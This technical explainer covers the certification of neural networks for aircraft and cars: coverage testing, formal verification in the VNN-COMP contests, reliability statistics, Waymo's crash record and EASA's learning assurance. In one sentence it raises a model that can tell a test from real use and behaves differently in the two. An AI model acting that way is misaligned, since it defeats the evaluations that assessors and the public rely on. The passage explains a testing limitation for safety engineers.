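A very small network shows what happens to coverage. It receives two sensor readings, a and b, each between 0 and 1, and should output how far apart they are. It has two hidden neurons and adds up their results:

- first neuron: max(0, a − b)
- second neuron: max(0, b − a)
- output: first neuron + second neuron

Many neural networks use the function max(0, z), called a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A programmer might write it as "if z is greater than 0, keep z, otherwise use 0", inside a loop over the neurons.

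A single test with a = 0.9 and b = 0.2 runs the loop twice, with z = 0.7 for the first neuron and z = −0.7 for the second. Every statement runs, and the decision comes out true once and false once. Because the decision contains only one condition, this one test also achieves MC/DC and so meets the coverage rule for Level A.

Now suppose that training has gone slightly wrong and the network subtracts the second neuron instead of adding it.

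| Test | First neuron | Second neuron | Correct network | Faulty network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.9, b = 0.2 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| a = 0.2, b = 0.9 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | −0.7 |

The faulty network passes the first test with full coverage but is wrong for every input in which b is larger than a. If a programmer had made the same mistake in code with one line for "a is larger" and another for "b is larger", the coverage tool would have reported that the second line never ran. In the network, the mistake is a number in a file, and the code that uses the number runs every time. The effect also occurs outside toy examples. Dmitriev and colleagues cite an earlier finding that one randomly picked input achieved 100% code coverage of a neural network.

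The ReLU is a partial exception, because an engineer could treat each neuron's ReLU as a branch and require tests that switch every neuron both on and off. In the example, the second neuron stays at zero during the first test, so this measure would reveal a gap, and the obvious extra test exposes the error. Researchers have proposed coverage measures like this.

Branch coverage is less useful for larger networks. A modest number of tests may switch each neuron on and off without producing the combination that causes trouble, because 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. A gap in coverage is also harder to interpret. When a line of ordinary code has not run, an engineer can read it and ask what it is for, but the engineer learns very little from seeing that neuron 217 stayed at zero. Some networks use smooth curves instead of ReLUs, or run on processors that compute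 the maximum in one instruction. Their code has no separate branches for a neuron being on or off, so any input gives full coverage.

The search for unintended behaviour fails for a trained model because no weight has a requirement of its own, practically all the code runs on every test, and harmful weights look exactly like harmless ones.

### Data as a specification

The most natural objection is that the training data is a detailed specification of the network. Low-level requirements must contain enough information to write code from, and a training set, a network architecture and the training settings contain enough for a framework to produce the trained network. Aravantinos and Diehl therefore propose counting these as the low-level requirements.

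Dmitriev and colleagues took a similar approach to the runway signs, treating the training set as the model's requirements and reviewing it for accuracy, consistency and compliance with the requirements for the network. Their final synthetic dataset had 500 images from a flight simulator, 275 of them (55%) for training. A reviewer can look at 275 images in an afternoon, but the training sets of commercial perception systems are far too large for that.

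Engineers can also trace training data to requirements. But if a requirement mentions an urban setting and every training image is urban, linking all the images to that word does not justify including any particular image. Aravantinos and Diehl suggest writing an intermediate document that divides the setting into parts, such as one-way streets and roundabouts, and linking each image to its part. A part with no linked images then reveals a gap in the data, much as a requirement with no linked code reveals a missing function.

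This recovers something useful, but only between the requirements and the data. An ordinary low-level requirement applies to every input in the range it mentions. A labelled image gives the right answer for one input, and training doesn't guarantee that the network gets even that one right. The number of possible 128 × 128 colour images has more than 118,000 digits, and the 275 examples specify the right answer for almost none of them. A reviewer for a safety conference made the same criticism of Aravantinos and Diehl's proposal, saying that it gives nobody any more confidence that the trained network meets its high-level requirements. The conference rejected the paper, and Aravantinos and Diehl printed the reviews as an appendix.

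Another proposal is to trace the weights themselves by having the framework record which training examples most influenced each one. Aravantinos and Diehl accept that this is feasible but think it irrelevant in practice, because a reviewer who followed such a link would not understand what was at either end. Since they wrote in 2018, researchers have connected some patterns of neuron activity with recognisable concepts. This partial understanding is of limited use for certification, because tracing is meant to find any part that nobody can justify, and nearly all of the model would still fit that description.

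### ACAS Xu, where the right answer is known

The objection is much stronger when the specification is complete. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers computed a table in advance that scores five pieces of advice for each encounter with another aircraft: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The table took up more than 2 gigabytes, a lot for an aircraft computer, so researchers trained 45 networks to reproduce it in under 3 megabytes.

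Each network handles one combination of the previous advice (five possibilities) and the time until the two aircraft are at the same height (nine values). It has 300 neurons in six layers, about 13,000 parameters, and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, the direction it is in, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

The individual weights in these networks have no requirements either, but this matters less because the table gives the right answer for every entry. An engineer can run the networks on all the entries and list every disagreement. Functions with such a reference are not rare. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the avionics company Collins Aerospace used a compact network to replace a computationally intensive algorithm that recommends cruising altitudes. Engineers can still use the old algorithm on the ground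 to check the network's answers.

The comparison does not cover the points between the table's entries, where an aircraft will nearly always be. Formal verification can cover them, because it proves a statement about every input in a range. In 2017 Katz, Barrett and colleagues published ten properties that the ACAS Xu networks should have, together with a program called Reluplex to check them. Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear constraints, to networks with ReLUs. One property is that the advice must not be "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. Another is that "clear of conflict" must never have the worst score when an intruder is far away and much slower.

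The checks have since become a standard exercise. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the latest annual contest between verification programs. The contest applies four of the properties to all 45 networks and the other six to one network each, for a total of 186 checks. The original runs took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In 2026 the three best programs settled all 186 within a limit of 116 seconds per check. They proved that the property held in 139 checks and found counterexamples in the other 47.

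Most of the counterexamples concern the distant, slower intruder. Each is a specific encounter that an engineer can look up in the original table to find out whether the network departs from the table or the property was too strict. The 139 proofs provide guarantees over infinitely many inputs, which no amount of testing could do. Even together, they do not prove that the aircraft will avoid a collision, because that depends on a series of decisions during which the system switches between networks and both aircraft move.

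### A proof on two neurons

The sensor network from the coverage example is small enough that a person can verify by hand that its output never exceeds 1.5 for any readings between 0 and 1.

*Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2025) describes the basic technique, in which the verifier passes an interval through the network instead of a single number. To find the highest possible value of a weighted sum, it uses the upper end of each input's interval if the weight is positive and the lower end if the weight is negative. For the lowest value, it does the reverse.

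1. In the first neuron, a has weight 1 and b has weight −1. The lowest value of a − b is 0 − 1 = −1 and the highest is 1 − 0 = 1.
2. The ReLU replaces negative values by zero, so the first neuron lies between 0 and 1. The same calculation gives the same interval for the second neuron.
3. The output is the sum of the two, so it lies between 0 and 2.

Since 2 is more than 1.5, the proof attempt fails, although the claim is true. The interval for the output allows both neurons to equal 1 at once, which is impossible because a would have to be larger than b and b larger than a. Intervals computed this way are never too narrow, so a successful proof is valid, but they are often too wide.

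One remedy is to keep a formula for each neuron in terms of earlier neurons, which preserves the connection between them but takes more computation. Another is to split the problem into two cases. If a is at least as large as b, the second neuron is zero and the output is a − b, which is at most 1. If b is larger, the same reasoning applies with the neurons exchanged. The output is at most 1 in both cases, which proves the claim.

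An engineer using the same method would have found the error that coverage missed, but only after thinking to check that the output is never negative. An attempt to prove this claim would fail on the faulty network and could produce the readings 0.2 and 0.9 as a counterexample.

Each ReLU whose input could be either positive or negative may double the number of cases, so a network with 300 neurons could in principle need 2³⁰⁰ cases. In practice, good bounds determine the sign of most neurons' inputs without splitting. The leading verifiers combine bounding with splitting and run the calculation on graphics processors.

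### How large a network

For the second year running, the largest network in the contest is VGG-16, an older image classifier with 138 million parameters that also appears in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. In 2026 the winning program, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 properties set for VGG-16. Some of these properties allow a change to only one pixel, and others allow small changes to all 150,528 numbers in the image.

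However, a model's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The contest also includes two vision transformers, which use the type of architecture behind today's language models. Their contributors reduced them to two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters to make verification feasible. Although they are about 2,000 times smaller than VGG-16, the winner proved only 123 of the 200 properties. Current large language models are transformers more than a thousand times the size of VGG-16.

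A program called ACT reported proofs of all 200, though it finished tenth overall. This may be a real achievement, but the result can't confirm it, because the benchmark's designers had removed nearly all the cases with counterexamples. A program that always answered "proved" would also have scored 200. Eight of the 13 programs gave at least one wrong or unsupported answer in the main part of the contest, including the winner, which gave one. The runner-up, vibecheck, gave none. Its developers built it over two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Ladner and colleagues hope that the contest will eventually require each program to output a proof that a separate checker can confirm.

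Developers can also train a network so that its properties are easier to prove, but this makes it less accurate. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten categories, ordinary networks classify well over 90% of images correctly. A network trained to withstand changes of up to 2/255 of the brightness range in every pixel classified 83.5% correctly, and the best verifier could prove that it withstood such changes on 66% of the images. For changes of up to 8/255, the figures for the same architecture were 57% and 35%, which are too low for a detector in a car.

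### No formula for a pedestrian

The main problem with verifying perception is that nobody knows what to prove, and faster verifiers would not solve it. "The intruder is far away" is a condition on one of ACAS Xu's five inputs, whereas "the image contains a pedestrian" is a condition on many thousands of pixel values that nobody has ever written down. A formula that sorted all images correctly would be a perfect pedestrian detector, and the manufacturer could install it in place of the network.

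Researchers therefore prove something else, usually robustness, which means that the network's answer for a given image stays the same under every small change to that image. A typical example is the contest's object-detection benchmark, which uses a simplified version of YOLO, a well-known detector, on images of 52 × 52 pixels. The verifier has to prove that, under any small disturbance to the image, the network still outputs at least one box for the same object with enough confidence. The winner proved this in 66 of 72 cases.

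These proofs cover only images whose pixels differ from those of the chosen images by no more than a small permitted amount. If the same pedestrian takes one step to the left, many pixels change by far more than that, and the proof no longer applies.

Another benchmark shows why robustness is still worth checking. Its three networks recognise traffic signs, and the best classifies 96% of German test images correctly. The verifiers had to prove that the classifications of a few images stay the same when the images are disturbed by various amounts. They proved none of the 45 properties and found counterexamples to 36. An assessor would have had no reason to expect this from the accuracy figure alone.

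A more ambitious approach lets a second network define the images. In one benchmark, a generator receives a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, and produces a picture of a vehicle at that distance. Another network estimates the distance from the picture. The estimate must be close to the distance the generator received, so the property now concerns a physical quantity. The two best programs proved 8 of the 21 properties and refuted 12. But such a proof applies only to pictures that the generator can produce. Someone still has to show that these include the pictures a camera will take on a real road, which is about as hard to formalise as the original claim.

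### Rounding

Even a correct proof about a well-specified network may not apply to the program that runs on the aircraft. Many verification algorithms treat the network's numbers as real numbers with unlimited precision, but computers typically store them with about seven significant digits and round after each operation.

Rounding can invalidate a proof about a network, as an exaggerated example shows. A network adds 100,000,000 to its input, applies a ReLU, and subtracts 100,000,000. With real numbers, the output equals the input as long as the input is positive, so a verifier can prove that inputs between 1 and 3 always give an output of at least 1. But in the usual 32-bit format, neighbouring numbers of this size are 8 apart. The computer rounds 100,000,003 to 100,000,000, so an input of 3 gives an output of 0, which is below the proven minimum.

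Real networks seldom contain such extreme weights, and their rounding errors are usually tiny, but the errors matter when the proved margin is also tiny. They have caused disputes in the contest over who is right. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that violated the stated conditions by a small tolerance, so one program could prove a property while another refuted a slightly looser version of it, and the rules could in principle count both as correct. Since 2026 the organisers have checked the input with no tolerance and calculated the output with one fixed version of one runtime. If the output misses the condition by at most 0.0001, the program still gets its points, but the result no longer counts against a rival program that reports a proof.

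Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this only makes the borderline cases reproducible. Another runtime may add the same numbers in a different order and get a slightly different result. A verifier can allow for its own rounding errors by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. PyRAT's developers say that its results are sound for floating-point arithmetic, but only when it runs on an ordinary processor, not a graphics card. A developer who wants credit for a proof would also have to show that the proof's margin is larger than any rounding error in the deployed program.

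## How much testing would show that an AI system is safe

When engineers can neither read a system's design nor prove enough about it, they can still run the system many times and count its failures. This method doesn't require understanding how the system works inside, so it applies to neural networks as well as ordinary code, but the number of runs needed makes it difficult.

### Three divided by the target

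Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who sees no failures in n trials can rule out a failure probability of p or more, at 95% confidence, if that chance is at most 5%.

1. The condition is (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05.
2. Taking logarithms of both sides gives n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).
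3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, and ln(0.05) is about −3, so n has to be at least about 3/p.

To show with 95% confidence that a component's probability of failure per use is below p, a tester needs about 3/p trials without a failure. For a limit of one failure in 1,000 uses, that is about 3,000 trials. Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, cites papers from 1934 and 1983 for this rule. For 99% confidence, the requirement rises to about 4.6/p. If one failure occurs during the test, the requirement at 95% confidence rises to about 4.7/p.

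The maximum acceptable probability of a catastrophic failure condition on an aircraft is about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. Showing with 95% confidence that a system meets this limit would take about 3 billion hours of testing without such a failure. That is about 340,000 years for one aircraft, or 340 years for a thousand aircraft flying day and night.

### Attempts to shorten the test

Butler and Finelli of NASA made this case in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), which is still cited. Their target was ten times stricter, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a whole ten-hour flight. Waiting for just the first failure would take an average of 1.14 million years with one computer on test, and 114 years with 10,000. Fault-tolerant systems are so expensive that a project can rarely afford to test more than ten.

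They also examined two ways to save time. In the first, testers fix each fault when they find it and extrapolate from the improvement. One experimental program failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and on fewer than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued perfectly, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd fault would take about 340,000 years, which matches the earlier figure only by coincidence. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that the returns diminish because faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so the remaining ones are rarer and rarer. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

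The other option is to test faster than real time. If a program receives one input a day in service and testers can run an input in a tenth of a second, the whole test takes 1.3 years. But a flight-control computer receives ten or more inputs every second, so testers have little idle time to skip.

Computers have become much cheaper since 1993. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini accept that very long simulated tests are now feasible. The doubt is then whether the simulator is realistic and whether outputs are correctly judged as right or wrong. This is a serious problem for perception, because testers learn little about a camera system from a billion simulated hours if the simulated rain looks wrong.

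According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 "highly recommends" probabilistic testing for software validation at SIL 4, but also states that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

### What earlier evidence can add

The calculation so far leaves out everything the assessor knew before the test, which Bayesian statistics can include. Littlewood and Strigini show that, for an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, the probability of surviving another t hours after t₀ hours without a failure is t₀ / (t₀ + t). For this observer, a system that has run for a thousand hours without a failure has only a 50% chance of running for another thousand without one.

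In the simplest version of their model, a prior opinion works like extra test time. If the opinion is equivalent to b failure-free hours and the system has already run for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another t hours without failing is (b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t). An assessor who can test for only a thousand hours but wants even odds of the system surviving a million more needs a prior opinion equivalent to 999,000 hours, so nearly all of the confidence comes from what the assessor already believed.

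An assessor could base such an opinion on the development method's record. If all n earlier projects met their target, and the assessor knows nothing else, the probability that the next one will meet it is (n + 1) / (n + 2). After ten successes in ten projects, that probability is about 92%.

In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini put more weight on the "probability of perfection". They argue that good development practice is evidence that a program has no dangerous faults at all, rather than evidence for any particular failure rate. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a program is perfect and has no idea how often it would fail if it isn't. After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of a failure in the next t₀ hours is at most 2.6%, compared with 50% for the observer with no opinion. The chance is small whatever the failure rate, because a program that fails often would probably have failed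 already, and one that fails rarely would probably survive the next period too.

This makes the good service record of airliners much more persuasive, if the 90% is justified. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) examines how to check such judgements. One reason to check them is that, according to Strigini in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (2025), the expensive analyses behind claims of very improbable accidents are "so often wrong".

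The argument is of little use for most perception networks. If a network has misread 4% of its test images, the assessor knows that it is not perfect. The argument could still help with a network that reproduces a known table, as in ACAS Xu, or with the conventional code around a model.

### Road deaths per mile

Testing is more promising for road safety because human drivers set a much lower standard. In 2013, the United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. At an average of 25 miles per hour, this is roughly 3 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of driving, nearly 300 times the aviation limit.

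In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock used the zero-failure formula to calculate that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that they are no more deadly than human drivers. A hundred cars driving around the clock would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. With 10,000 cars, it would take six weeks, as Kalra pointed out in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016).

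But even very good self-driving cars will have some fatal crashes. If they really were 20% safer than human drivers, they would have to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating a lower death rate at 95% confidence. Injuries are far more common than deaths, so demonstrating the same improvement for injuries would take 161 million miles. The death rate for human drivers also changes over time. In 1994, it was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles.

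Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, disputes the need for billions of miles. Using real crash data instead of engineering reliability models, he finds that "only millions" are typically enough, although Sweden, whose roads are already very safe, would need 1.9 billion. Part of the disagreement may be about what the testing must show. RAND also estimates millions of miles if no deaths occur, but billions if some occur and the improvement to be shown is small.

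### Waymo's 271 million miles

Waymo, a taxi company and sister company of Google, has the largest record of driverless driving. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo counts its crashes, regardless of fault, from the reports it must file with the US road-safety regulator. It compares these with police-reported crashes of human-driven passenger vehicles in the areas where it operates, leaving out motorways, and adjusts the human crash rates to reflect where in each city its cars drive most.

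| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |

The first row represents about three crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Chance can't plausibly explain the difference. With three crashes, the 95% upper limit on Waymo's true rate is about 0.03 per million miles, a seventh of the benchmark. The improvement varies by crash type. Waymo had 12 airbag crashes between vehicles at intersections, compared with an expected 241, and 34 front-to-rear airbag crashes, compared with an expected 57.

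Most criticism concerns the human benchmarks. Police never hear about many minor injuries, so Waymo raises the human injury rate using a national estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without this correction, the injury benchmark would fall to about 2.6, and Waymo's advantage would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo does not correct the other two benchmarks, which probably makes human drivers look slightly better than they are.

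Location matters more, because the human injury rate is 6.71 in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. A poor adjustment for where the cars drive could therefore distort the result considerably. The average human driver is also a fairly low standard. Kalra and Paddock cite figures in which alcohol was a factor in 41% of fatal US crashes, so a car could be safer than the average driver and still be less safe than a sober, attentive one.

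The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, independently compared Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers over roughly 50 million Waymo miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the result as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for humans. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) identifies Austin as an exception, but Waymo's own figures show 84% fewer injury crashes there.

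This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have had fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers on city streets in these areas. It is much weaker evidence about deaths, which the table combines with serious injuries. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over this distance, and even with no deaths, the distance would fall just short of RAND's 275 million miles. According to analysts cited by Quartz (2026), the evidence is also limited because the cars use only urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance.

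More driving will help with some of this. Waymo reported earlier that it was driving over 4 million miles a week. At that pace, another 275 million miles would take about 16 months, and RAND's 11 billion would take more than 50 years.

### A margin around a model's error rate

Unlike a flight-control computer, a perception model often makes errors on individual images. Its developer can measure the error rate on test images but also needs to know how far the true rate could be from it. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, bounds the likely difference if the samples are independent, without assuming anything about how errors arise.

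Let μ be the true error rate, m the rate observed on n samples, and ε the margin. The developer wants the chance that μ exceeds m by ε or more to be small.

1. For any positive number s, μ − m ≥ ε means the same as e^(sn(μ − m)) ≥ e^(snε). A positive quantity reaches a given threshold with a probability of at most its average divided by that threshold.
2. Since the samples are independent, the average of e^(sn(μ − m)) is a product of n factors, one for each sample. Each sample counts as 0 (right) or 1 (wrong), and for values in this range each factor is at most e^(s²/8).
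3. The probability is therefore at most e^(ns²/8 − snε). This is smallest when s = 4ε, which gives e^(−2nε²).

For 99% confidence, this bound must be at most 0.01, so the number of samples n must be at least ln(100) / (2ε²), where ε is the margin. With a margin of 0.001, n is about 2.3 million. If the developer also wants to rule out a true rate that is lower than the measured rate by more than the margin, n rises to 2.65 million.

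If a model misreads 2% of 2.3 million independent test images, we can be 99% confident that its true error rate is below 2.1%. That margin of 0.1 percentage points is useful for comparing models but far larger than 10⁻⁹. Making the margin ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many images, so a margin of 10⁻⁹ would take 2.3 × 10¹⁸. A camera that takes 30 images a second would need about 2.4 billion years to collect them.

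Hoeffding's bound is loose when errors are very rare. If the model made no errors on the 2.3 million images, the zero-failure formula would put its error rate below 2 × 10⁻⁶, 500 times lower than Hoeffding's limit of 0.001. But these rates are per image, and at 30 images a second, an error rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶ still allows one misread image about every four and a half hours.

The calculation also requires that the developer did not use the test images to choose the model. A developer who picks the best of k models on the same images has to replace ln(100) with ln(100k), which is a small increase for a few hundred candidates. But training selects from all possible settings of the parameters. One ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 parameters, and with 32 bits for each there are 2⁴¹⁶⁰⁰⁰ possible settings. A bound covering all of them would need over 140 billion examples.

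Researchers have found better bounds than this crude one, but these still work poorly for large networks. EASA's *MLEAP* (2024), a study by Airbus Protect and two partners, tested several bounds on aviation tasks. The results were precise for moderately sized networks and inconclusive for deep ones. A developer of a large model therefore depends mainly on fresh test data.

### How the assumptions fail

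A camera taking 30 images a second produces 2.3 million in 21 hours, but successive images are nearly identical, and a frozen model that misreads one will probably misread the next. The number of independent samples is therefore closer to the number of separate scenes. The model can also share errors with whatever marks its answers. Testers might let several other models vote on the correct label, but Tan cites research on more than 350 language models whose errors were substantially correlated.

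The test conditions must also match the conditions in service. A detector might miss one pedestrian in 10,000 in clear weather and one in 100 in heavy rain. If 1% of the test takes place in heavy rain, the measured miss rate is about 0.02%. In a city with heavy rain 10% of the time, the same detector would miss about 0.11% of pedestrians, more than five times the measured rate. A model that can tell a test from real use could behave differently in the two, even when the test conditions look realistic.

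Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, criticise safety arguments that assign one failure rate to a whole model. They divide the operational design domain into situations and estimate a separate rate for each. They suggest gathering some of the data in "shadow mode", in which the model processes real inputs but does not influence the vehicle. They applied the method to a network that detects people and vehicles in road scenes, and found local weaknesses and gaps in the data that a single overall rate had hidden. The drawback is that the method needs a lot of data. Three yes-or-no conditions, such as rain, strong wind and darkness, make eight situations, and a developer who wants the same guarantee in all of them needs 3/p failure-free trials in each.

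Finally, the system must stay the same. Littlewood and Strigini note that a faulty repair could make a program worse by any amount, and that the only way to regain confidence seems to be another long run without failures. Software updates raise the same problem. No single version of Waymo's software drove all 271 million miles, so the total covers a series of related systems. The surroundings can also change, for instance when a city gets a type of vehicle that the model has never encountered.

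### From a missed image to a missed sign

A model's error does not always cause an accident. A pilot may notice it, a later image may correct it, or a monitor may catch it, and these safeguards lower the reliability required of the model. Bishop, in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, accepts that testing cannot show that critical software such as avionics is ultra-reliable, but questions whether it always needs to be.

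Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, derives a failure limit for a neural network in an aircraft emergency-braking system. The network looks for no-entry signs in camera images while the aircraft taxis, and the system warns the crew when the aircraft approaches one. Pilots are supposed to watch for these signs anyway, so a failed warning counts as minor, and aviation guidance allows such failures a probability of 10⁻³ per flight hour. Pai divides this allowance among the parts of the system and gives the sign detector a limit of one failure in 5,000 taxi operations (2 × 10⁻⁴ per operation).

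The network can examine 12 images before the aircraft gets too close to stop. The system confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least six of them, so the system overlooks the sign only if the network misses it in seven or more. If misses were independent and each had probability q, the probability of overlooking the sign would be the sum, for k from 7 to 12, of C(12, k) qᵏ (1 − q)¹²⁻ᵏ, where C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k images out of 12.

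With q = 0.1 the result is about 5 × 10⁻⁵, which is within the limit, and with q = 0.124 it reaches the limit. Pai therefore requires the network to miss the sign in no more than one image in ten. Using the two-sided form of Hoeffding's bound, with a margin of 0.012 and 99.9% confidence, he calculates that a test would need about 26,400 independent samples, a realistic number.

This result depends almost entirely on the assumption that the network misses each image independently. By the same formula, a network that missed one image in 50 would overlook a sign with a probability of only about 10⁻⁹, which is implausible for a camera in low sun. The 12 images show the same sign in the same light, so the errors are likely to be correlated. Suppose the network never recognises 1% of signs, perhaps because of glare, and always recognises the rest. It misses only 1% of images, a tenth of the rate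 Pai allows, but the system overlooks one sign in 100, which is 50 times the limit.

Pai assumes that the images are independent when he sets the requirements, but acknowledges that they are not. He says that engineers must not rely on this assumption when they verify the finished system, and must test the system on realistic sequences of images. He also leaves out false alarms, and concedes that this makes the requirements more optimistic than they should be.

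A direct test would count signs instead of images. Showing that the system misses fewer than one sign in 5,000 would take about 15,000 approaches without a miss, according to the zero-failure formula. Pai assumes an average of two signs per flight, so this would require about 7,500 flights. It would require more if the flights kept returning to the same few airports, because repeated approaches to the same sign are not independent either.

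## Learning assurance and the new standards for trained components

These calculations all assume that the test data are independent, correctly labelled and typical of service. An assessor cannot check these assumptions from the final score alone. The solution proposed in aviation is learning assurance, in which the developer plans and records checks on the data, the training and the resulting model. EASA's definition, which Bezzecchi and colleagues reproduce, requires adequate confidence that the developer has found and corrected the errors in the learning process, so that the component meets its requirements, generalises to new inputs and is robust.

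A model may still miss aircraft even if its developer labels every image correctly and documents every training run. Learning assurance therefore also includes tests of the finished model, and regulators disagree about how much to rely on those tests and how much on the development records.

### From a V to a W

EASA developed the process with Daedalean, a Swiss company that makes flight software based on machine learning. Their first joint project ran from July 2019 to March 2020 and used a camera system for landing guidance as its example. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes the second, which ended in May 2021 and used a camera system for detecting other aircraft. Daedalean wanted to sell such products, so it was helping to design the process under which it would probably seek approval. This is normal in aviation,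 where manufacturers also sit on the committees that write software standards. Under the disclaimer in CoDANN II, the project creates no expectation of later approval.

The new process replaces the single V of ordinary software development with two Vs that form a W. The first V runs from the requirements down through the data to training, then up to a check of the trained model. The second runs down to the implementation on the aircraft's computer, then up to a check of the program that will run in flight.

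| Step | What the developer does | Evidence it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Defines the intended use, the operational design domain (ODD) and the quality the data must have | Requirements, a range for each operating condition, records of expert review |
| Data management | Collects, labels and prepares data and divides them into three sets | Data sources, labelling rules, a record of every change to the data, results of quality checks |
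| Learning process management | Chooses performance measures, candidate models and a training environment | A training plan with reasons for the choices |
| Training | Trains the candidates and selects one | The selected model, its settings and a history of the runs |
| Learning process verification | Evaluates the selected model on the test set | Performance figures, bounds on the error for new inputs, a list of failures |
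| Implementation | Converts the model to run on the aircraft's computer | The deployed version and a description of each conversion |
| Inference model verification | Checks the converted model on that computer | Results for accuracy, execution time and memory |
| Data and learning verification | Checks independently that the team used the right data throughout | A record that links the data to the requirements and to each later step |

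Engineers then test the whole system against its requirements, as they would any other.

### Describing the use before collecting data

The developer of a camera that warns the pilot of other aircraft starts by writing down who will use it, for which tasks and with what training. Issue 2 of EASA's Concept Paper, the agency's main guidance on machine learning, also calls for scenarios in which the system isn't working properly, and for involving users' representatives from planning to approval.

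The application then gets an AI level, which depends on how much authority people keep. At Level 1 the system informs or advises, and a person decides. At Level 2 the system makes decisions and acts on them, but a person monitors it and can intervene. At Level 3 a person steps in only after an alert, or not at all. The AI level is easy to confuse with the assurance level, which depends on how bad a failure could be. A system that only advises has AI Level 1, but it could still need a high assurance level if the pilot had no way to notice bad advice. Both levels affect how many of EASA's objectives apply.

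The ODD defines a range for each operating condition, such as visibility, the height of the sun and the distance to the other aircraft. Some ranges depend on one another. For example, very cold air is normal at high altitude but not over a desert at noon. Experts in both the aircraft system and the model review the ranges for correctness and completeness.

New requirements often appear during training. Suppose the team finds that its model detects aircraft reliably only within 2 kilometres, not the planned 3. At a closing speed of 200 metres per second, the pilot will get 10 seconds of warning instead of 15. EASA expects the developer to pass such a "derived" requirement to the people who assess the system's safety, because a machine-learning team might see it as only a small loss of range.

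### Is the data set complete?

Labelling involves decisions about safety. Whoever writes the labelling rules has to decide, for example, whether to mark an aircraft that is two pixels wide and that a person can find only by comparing several frames. A developer who buys labels from another company has to specify the quality they must reach. When cleaning the data, the team has to determine whether an unusual measurement is a sensor fault, which it should remove, or the only recording of a very fast aircraft, which it should keep.

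The harder task is to show that the data cover the ODD. One method in the Concept Paper divides each operating condition into ranges and counts the examples in every combination. Even a large collection can leave many combinations empty. Evans (2025), in *Certifying the Future*, reports that Iris Automation flew over 17,000 encounters between aircraft to train its detection software. If a developer chose six conditions that stay roughly constant during an encounter and divided each into five ranges, there would be 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations. If each encounter were equally likely to fall into any combination, about a third of the combinations would have no examples. Real flights concentrate in good weather, so more would be empty.

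Some of the empty combinations may be impossible, and experts can remove them. For the rest, the developer can collect more images in flight, alter existing ones or generate synthetic ones. EASA accepts that no single method can show that the data are complete. Drawing on the MLEAP study, it expects a case-by-case assessment using several methods and, in most cases, extensive expert judgement, so an assessor will get a reasoned opinion rather than proof that the data are complete.

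The developer also divides the data into three sets. The training set is used to determine the parameters, the validation set to help choose between candidate models, and the test set for the final evaluation. A careless split can make that evaluation unreliable. If a developer takes video from test flights and sets aside one frame in five at random for testing, 96% of the test frames will have at least one immediate neighbour in the data used for development, and neighbouring frames are nearly identical. Assigning whole flights to one set or another avoids most of the problem, though flights over the same town on the same day may still be too similar.

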